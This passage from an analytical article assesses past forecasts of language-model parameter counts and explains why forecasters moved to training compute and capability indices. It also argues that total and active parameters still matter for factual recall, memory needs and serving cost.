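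Villalobos and colleagues expected a sudden jump in model size by one rich developer to discourage others from competing with smaller models, at least where scaling laws held. Yet by December 2024 Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, both smaller than GPT-3, had overtaken the original GPT-4. We can judge the prediction without knowing GPT-4's exact size, because almost any credible figure is larger than GPT-3's.

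#### Erdil's probabilities

Erdil expected the next generation, which he identified with GPT-5 and Claude 4, to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size. His 80% forecast can't be scored because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models. Outside evidence on GPT-5 is mixed. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated at 200 billion parameters. Li's revised formula gives 1.9 trillion for GPT-5, slightly above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion.

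Li has some evidence against SemiAnalysis's account, at least for the later versions. Models that share a base often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Each successive release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the one before on less than 10% of the questions that both got wrong, which is typical of separately trained models. Li warns that these comparisons rest on few questions, and they don't measure the size of any of the models.

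Open-weight models of the time mostly count against the prediction, since even Kimi K2 had only a trillion parameters. But Erdil was writing about the leading models, most of which were closed.

His 60% prediction has the same problem, because whether it comes true depends on GPT-5's size. Tenfold growth would require a successor with 2 trillion parameters if GPT-5 had 200 billion, but 19 trillion if it had 1.9 trillion. Among open-weight models, the total parameter count rose 2.8-fold in the year from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. Three years at that rate would produce a 22-fold increase, but one pair of models can't establish a rate.

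Erdil also guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would beat 100-trillion-parameter models for most customers. He calculated that a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 could run at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens. His guess has held up so far. The largest open-weight models are in his range, as are Li's revised estimates for several leading closed models, and no 100-trillion-parameter language model is on sale.

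### The move to compute and capability

In 2020, Cotra already treated compute as the main quantity. She considered it more "fundamental" than parameter count because it allows comparisons between very different designs. Forecasters can also project it from budgets, chip prices and the length of training runs. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that most systematic forecasting now extends trends of this kind, and that frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a later forecasting model, uses scaling laws to set an upper limit on the compute a transformative model could need, then projects investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

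Regulation is another reason to track compute. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, and Epoch AI projects how many models will pass such thresholds by 2030.

Secret parameter counts also make training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B from its parameter count and dataset size. For closed models, it often has to rely on less precise evidence. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ instead, because the model outperformed an earlier one known to have used that much.

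Compute also leaves out the algorithmic progress that threw off Cotra's forecast. Capability indices avoid this problem by measuring what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so outsiders can rate a closed model without knowing its size or compute. In Epoch AI's data, the leading score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Such an index shows how fast models are improving, but it can't separate the effects of size, training and reasoning time.

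### Reasons to keep tracking size

Factual recall still depends on model size. Among models of the same size, scores on reasoning tests rise quickly, but recall of obscure facts hardly improves. In Li's revised analysis of mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, compared with 41% for active parameters. A forecast of benchmark scores could therefore be right about reasoning but overestimate how many facts a small model can recall without looking them up.

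Size also determines how much memory a model needs, and so who can run it. Anyone can download Qwen 3.8 Max, but few can run it at full size, because it takes up 2.4 terabytes with 8-bit parameters. The 95 billion parameters it uses on each token would fit in 95 gigabytes. NVIDIA says that running the model takes data-center-scale hardware, and describes a setup on a rack of its GB300 chips.

The cost of serving users depends on both total and active parameters. Neither can be inferred from training compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute to train as a much larger model trained on less.
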